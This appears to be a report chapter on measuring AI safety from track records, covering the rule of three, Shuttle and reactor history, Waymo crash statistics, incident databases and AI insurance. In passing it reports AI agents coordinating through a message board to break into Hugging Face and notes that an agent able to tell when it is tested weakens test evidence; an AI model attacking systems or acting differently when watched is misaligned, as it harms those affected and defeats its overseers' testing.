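(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If each independent trial has a small probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure.

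| Record without a failure | Upper limit on the rate | Claim at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reactor-years before 1975 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 24 Shuttle flights before *Challenger* | 1 in 8 | 1 in 100,000 |

Neither record came close to supporting the claim. Even if each early Shuttle flight had a 1 in 12 chance of being lost, there was a 12% chance that the first 24 would all return safely. The reactor estimate was based on the fault trees, but Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that they could justify high confidence in a rate well below the limit set by experience.

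To show from experience alone that its AI agent causes a certain kind of accident less than once in a million runs, a company needs 3 million runs without such an accident. If one occurs, the company needs about 4.7 million runs in total. This is possible for software, since a thousand copies working at once would finish 3 million ten-minute runs in three weeks.

However, the rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble those the company wants to predict. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared a message board, and hundreds of them joined the same attack, so counting each agent as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Millions of test runs are also weak evidence about ordinary use if the agent can tell when it is being tested.

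A count of safe uses has to restart when the system changes in a way that could affect its risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, barely fell over the first 25 flights, and sometimes rose. One increase came when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that total risk rose by about 80%. Someone who added up safe flights from before and after the change would have missed this increase.

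An AI agent that completes 500,000 tasks a week needs six weeks to reach 3 million, so if its developer replaces the underlying model every month, no single model completes that many. Some of the evidence from the old model may still apply to the new one. The designers of the Delta rocket started from an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in half of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Benjamin and colleagues found that Delta had almost none of the hidden risk of a new rocket. But Delta's engineers knew which parts they had kept, while a developer that retrains an AI model usually can't tell which of its abilities have stayed the same.

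### Driverless cars

The best measurements of an AI system's safety come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles on their own. Waymo calculated that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
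|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |

Waymo could calculate this because it knows which system was driving and how far it drove, an injury is a fairly clear harm, and people have driven on the same streets for decades. It didn't have to define AI, although the choice of definition can greatly change the accident rate calculated for a whole class of systems.

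Estimating the human crash rate took the most work. Waymo used police records and mileage from the same counties, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the difference between the human rate and Waymo's would be about 74%. Waymo also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because police record a collision between two cars as one crash even though two drivers have crashed. Dividing crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

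The choice of baseline is also debatable. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. That is the right comparison for estimating how the taxis would change the number of injuries if they replaced average driving, but a careful driver deciding whether to take one would want a comparison with careful drivers.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but other researchers found much the same. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers first had to discard hundreds of duplicate records and then judge which of 736 crashes were serious enough to count, and they kept only 22%. They could calculate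 a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies report their crashes but not their mileage.

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so it leaves out freeway risks. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to corrective steps. The state called the problem "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

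Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have counted as injury crashes even if the analysis had included freeways. A car that drives through a closed lane and misses the workers by chance adds miles to the record but no injuries. Eroded seals on the Shuttle were a similar warning, and a count of lost vehicles left them out. To measure this danger, analysts would need to know how often cars enter construction zones per million freeway miles, and the same rate for human drivers.

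By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and one had no fix yet. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one makes a mistake, thousands of others may make it in the same situation. When a person misunderstands a road closure, by contrast, other drivers may still get it right. The cars' average accident rate can therefore be low while the chance of many accidents on the same day is higher than it would be with human drivers.

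### Incidents without miles

General-purpose AI models have no unit of use comparable to the miles a car is driven. If each use were counted as one, asking a chatbot for a recipe would count the same as letting an agent work on a company's accounts all night. The harms range from bad medical advice to fraud, and nobody knows how often many of them would have happened without AI.

Lists of incidents do exist. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone or something. The OECD has a similar monitor that searches news articles automatically. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up from 149 in 2023.

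That is an increase of 56%, but it doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. If people used AI twice as much in 2024, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%. If use stayed the same but journalists became twice as likely to report an incident, the true number of incidents also fell by 22%. Nobody can tell from the count alone which explanation is right, just as the IIHS researchers couldn't tell how often other companies' driverless cars crash.

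Incident databases also miss harms that nobody notices. A melted reactor core is hard to overlook, but someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that a model made the decision. The databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, and analysts could use them to add scenarios to a risk model. To turn incident counts into rates, developers would have to publish how much people use their systems for particular kinds of work, as Waymo publishes its mileage.

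### What insurers will cover

Insurers need to estimate risk accurately because they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers to competitors if they charge too much. Their treatment of AI is therefore some evidence of whether anyone can price its risk.

Some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, introduced standard wording that lets them easily exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

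An insurer may be able to price a risk that it excludes from a policy. Insurers removed cyberattacks from many general policies and then sold separate cover for them, and something similar has begun with AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. For example, a policy could pay out if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard before they get insurance.

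Policies like Armilla's work for much the same reason as the driverless-car figures. Each policy covers a named system and defines what counts as failure, and testers can measure how well the system worked at the start. The policy also caps the payout, so the insurer only has to estimate how often claims will reach the limit, not how bad the worst case could be. An insurer's willingness to sell such cover is therefore weak evidence that anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

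Insurers worry most about having to pay many claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at the same time.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $18 million in fewer than one year in a hundred. But if every customer relies on the same model and a single fault in that model causes all the claims, the insurer will most likely pay nothing for centuries and then owe $10 billion in one year. The average cost is the same in both cases. After ten years without a claim, the insurer could be almost certain that its customers' risks were not independent. But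 by the rule of three, it could rule out only a shared fault that occurs more often than about once in three years.
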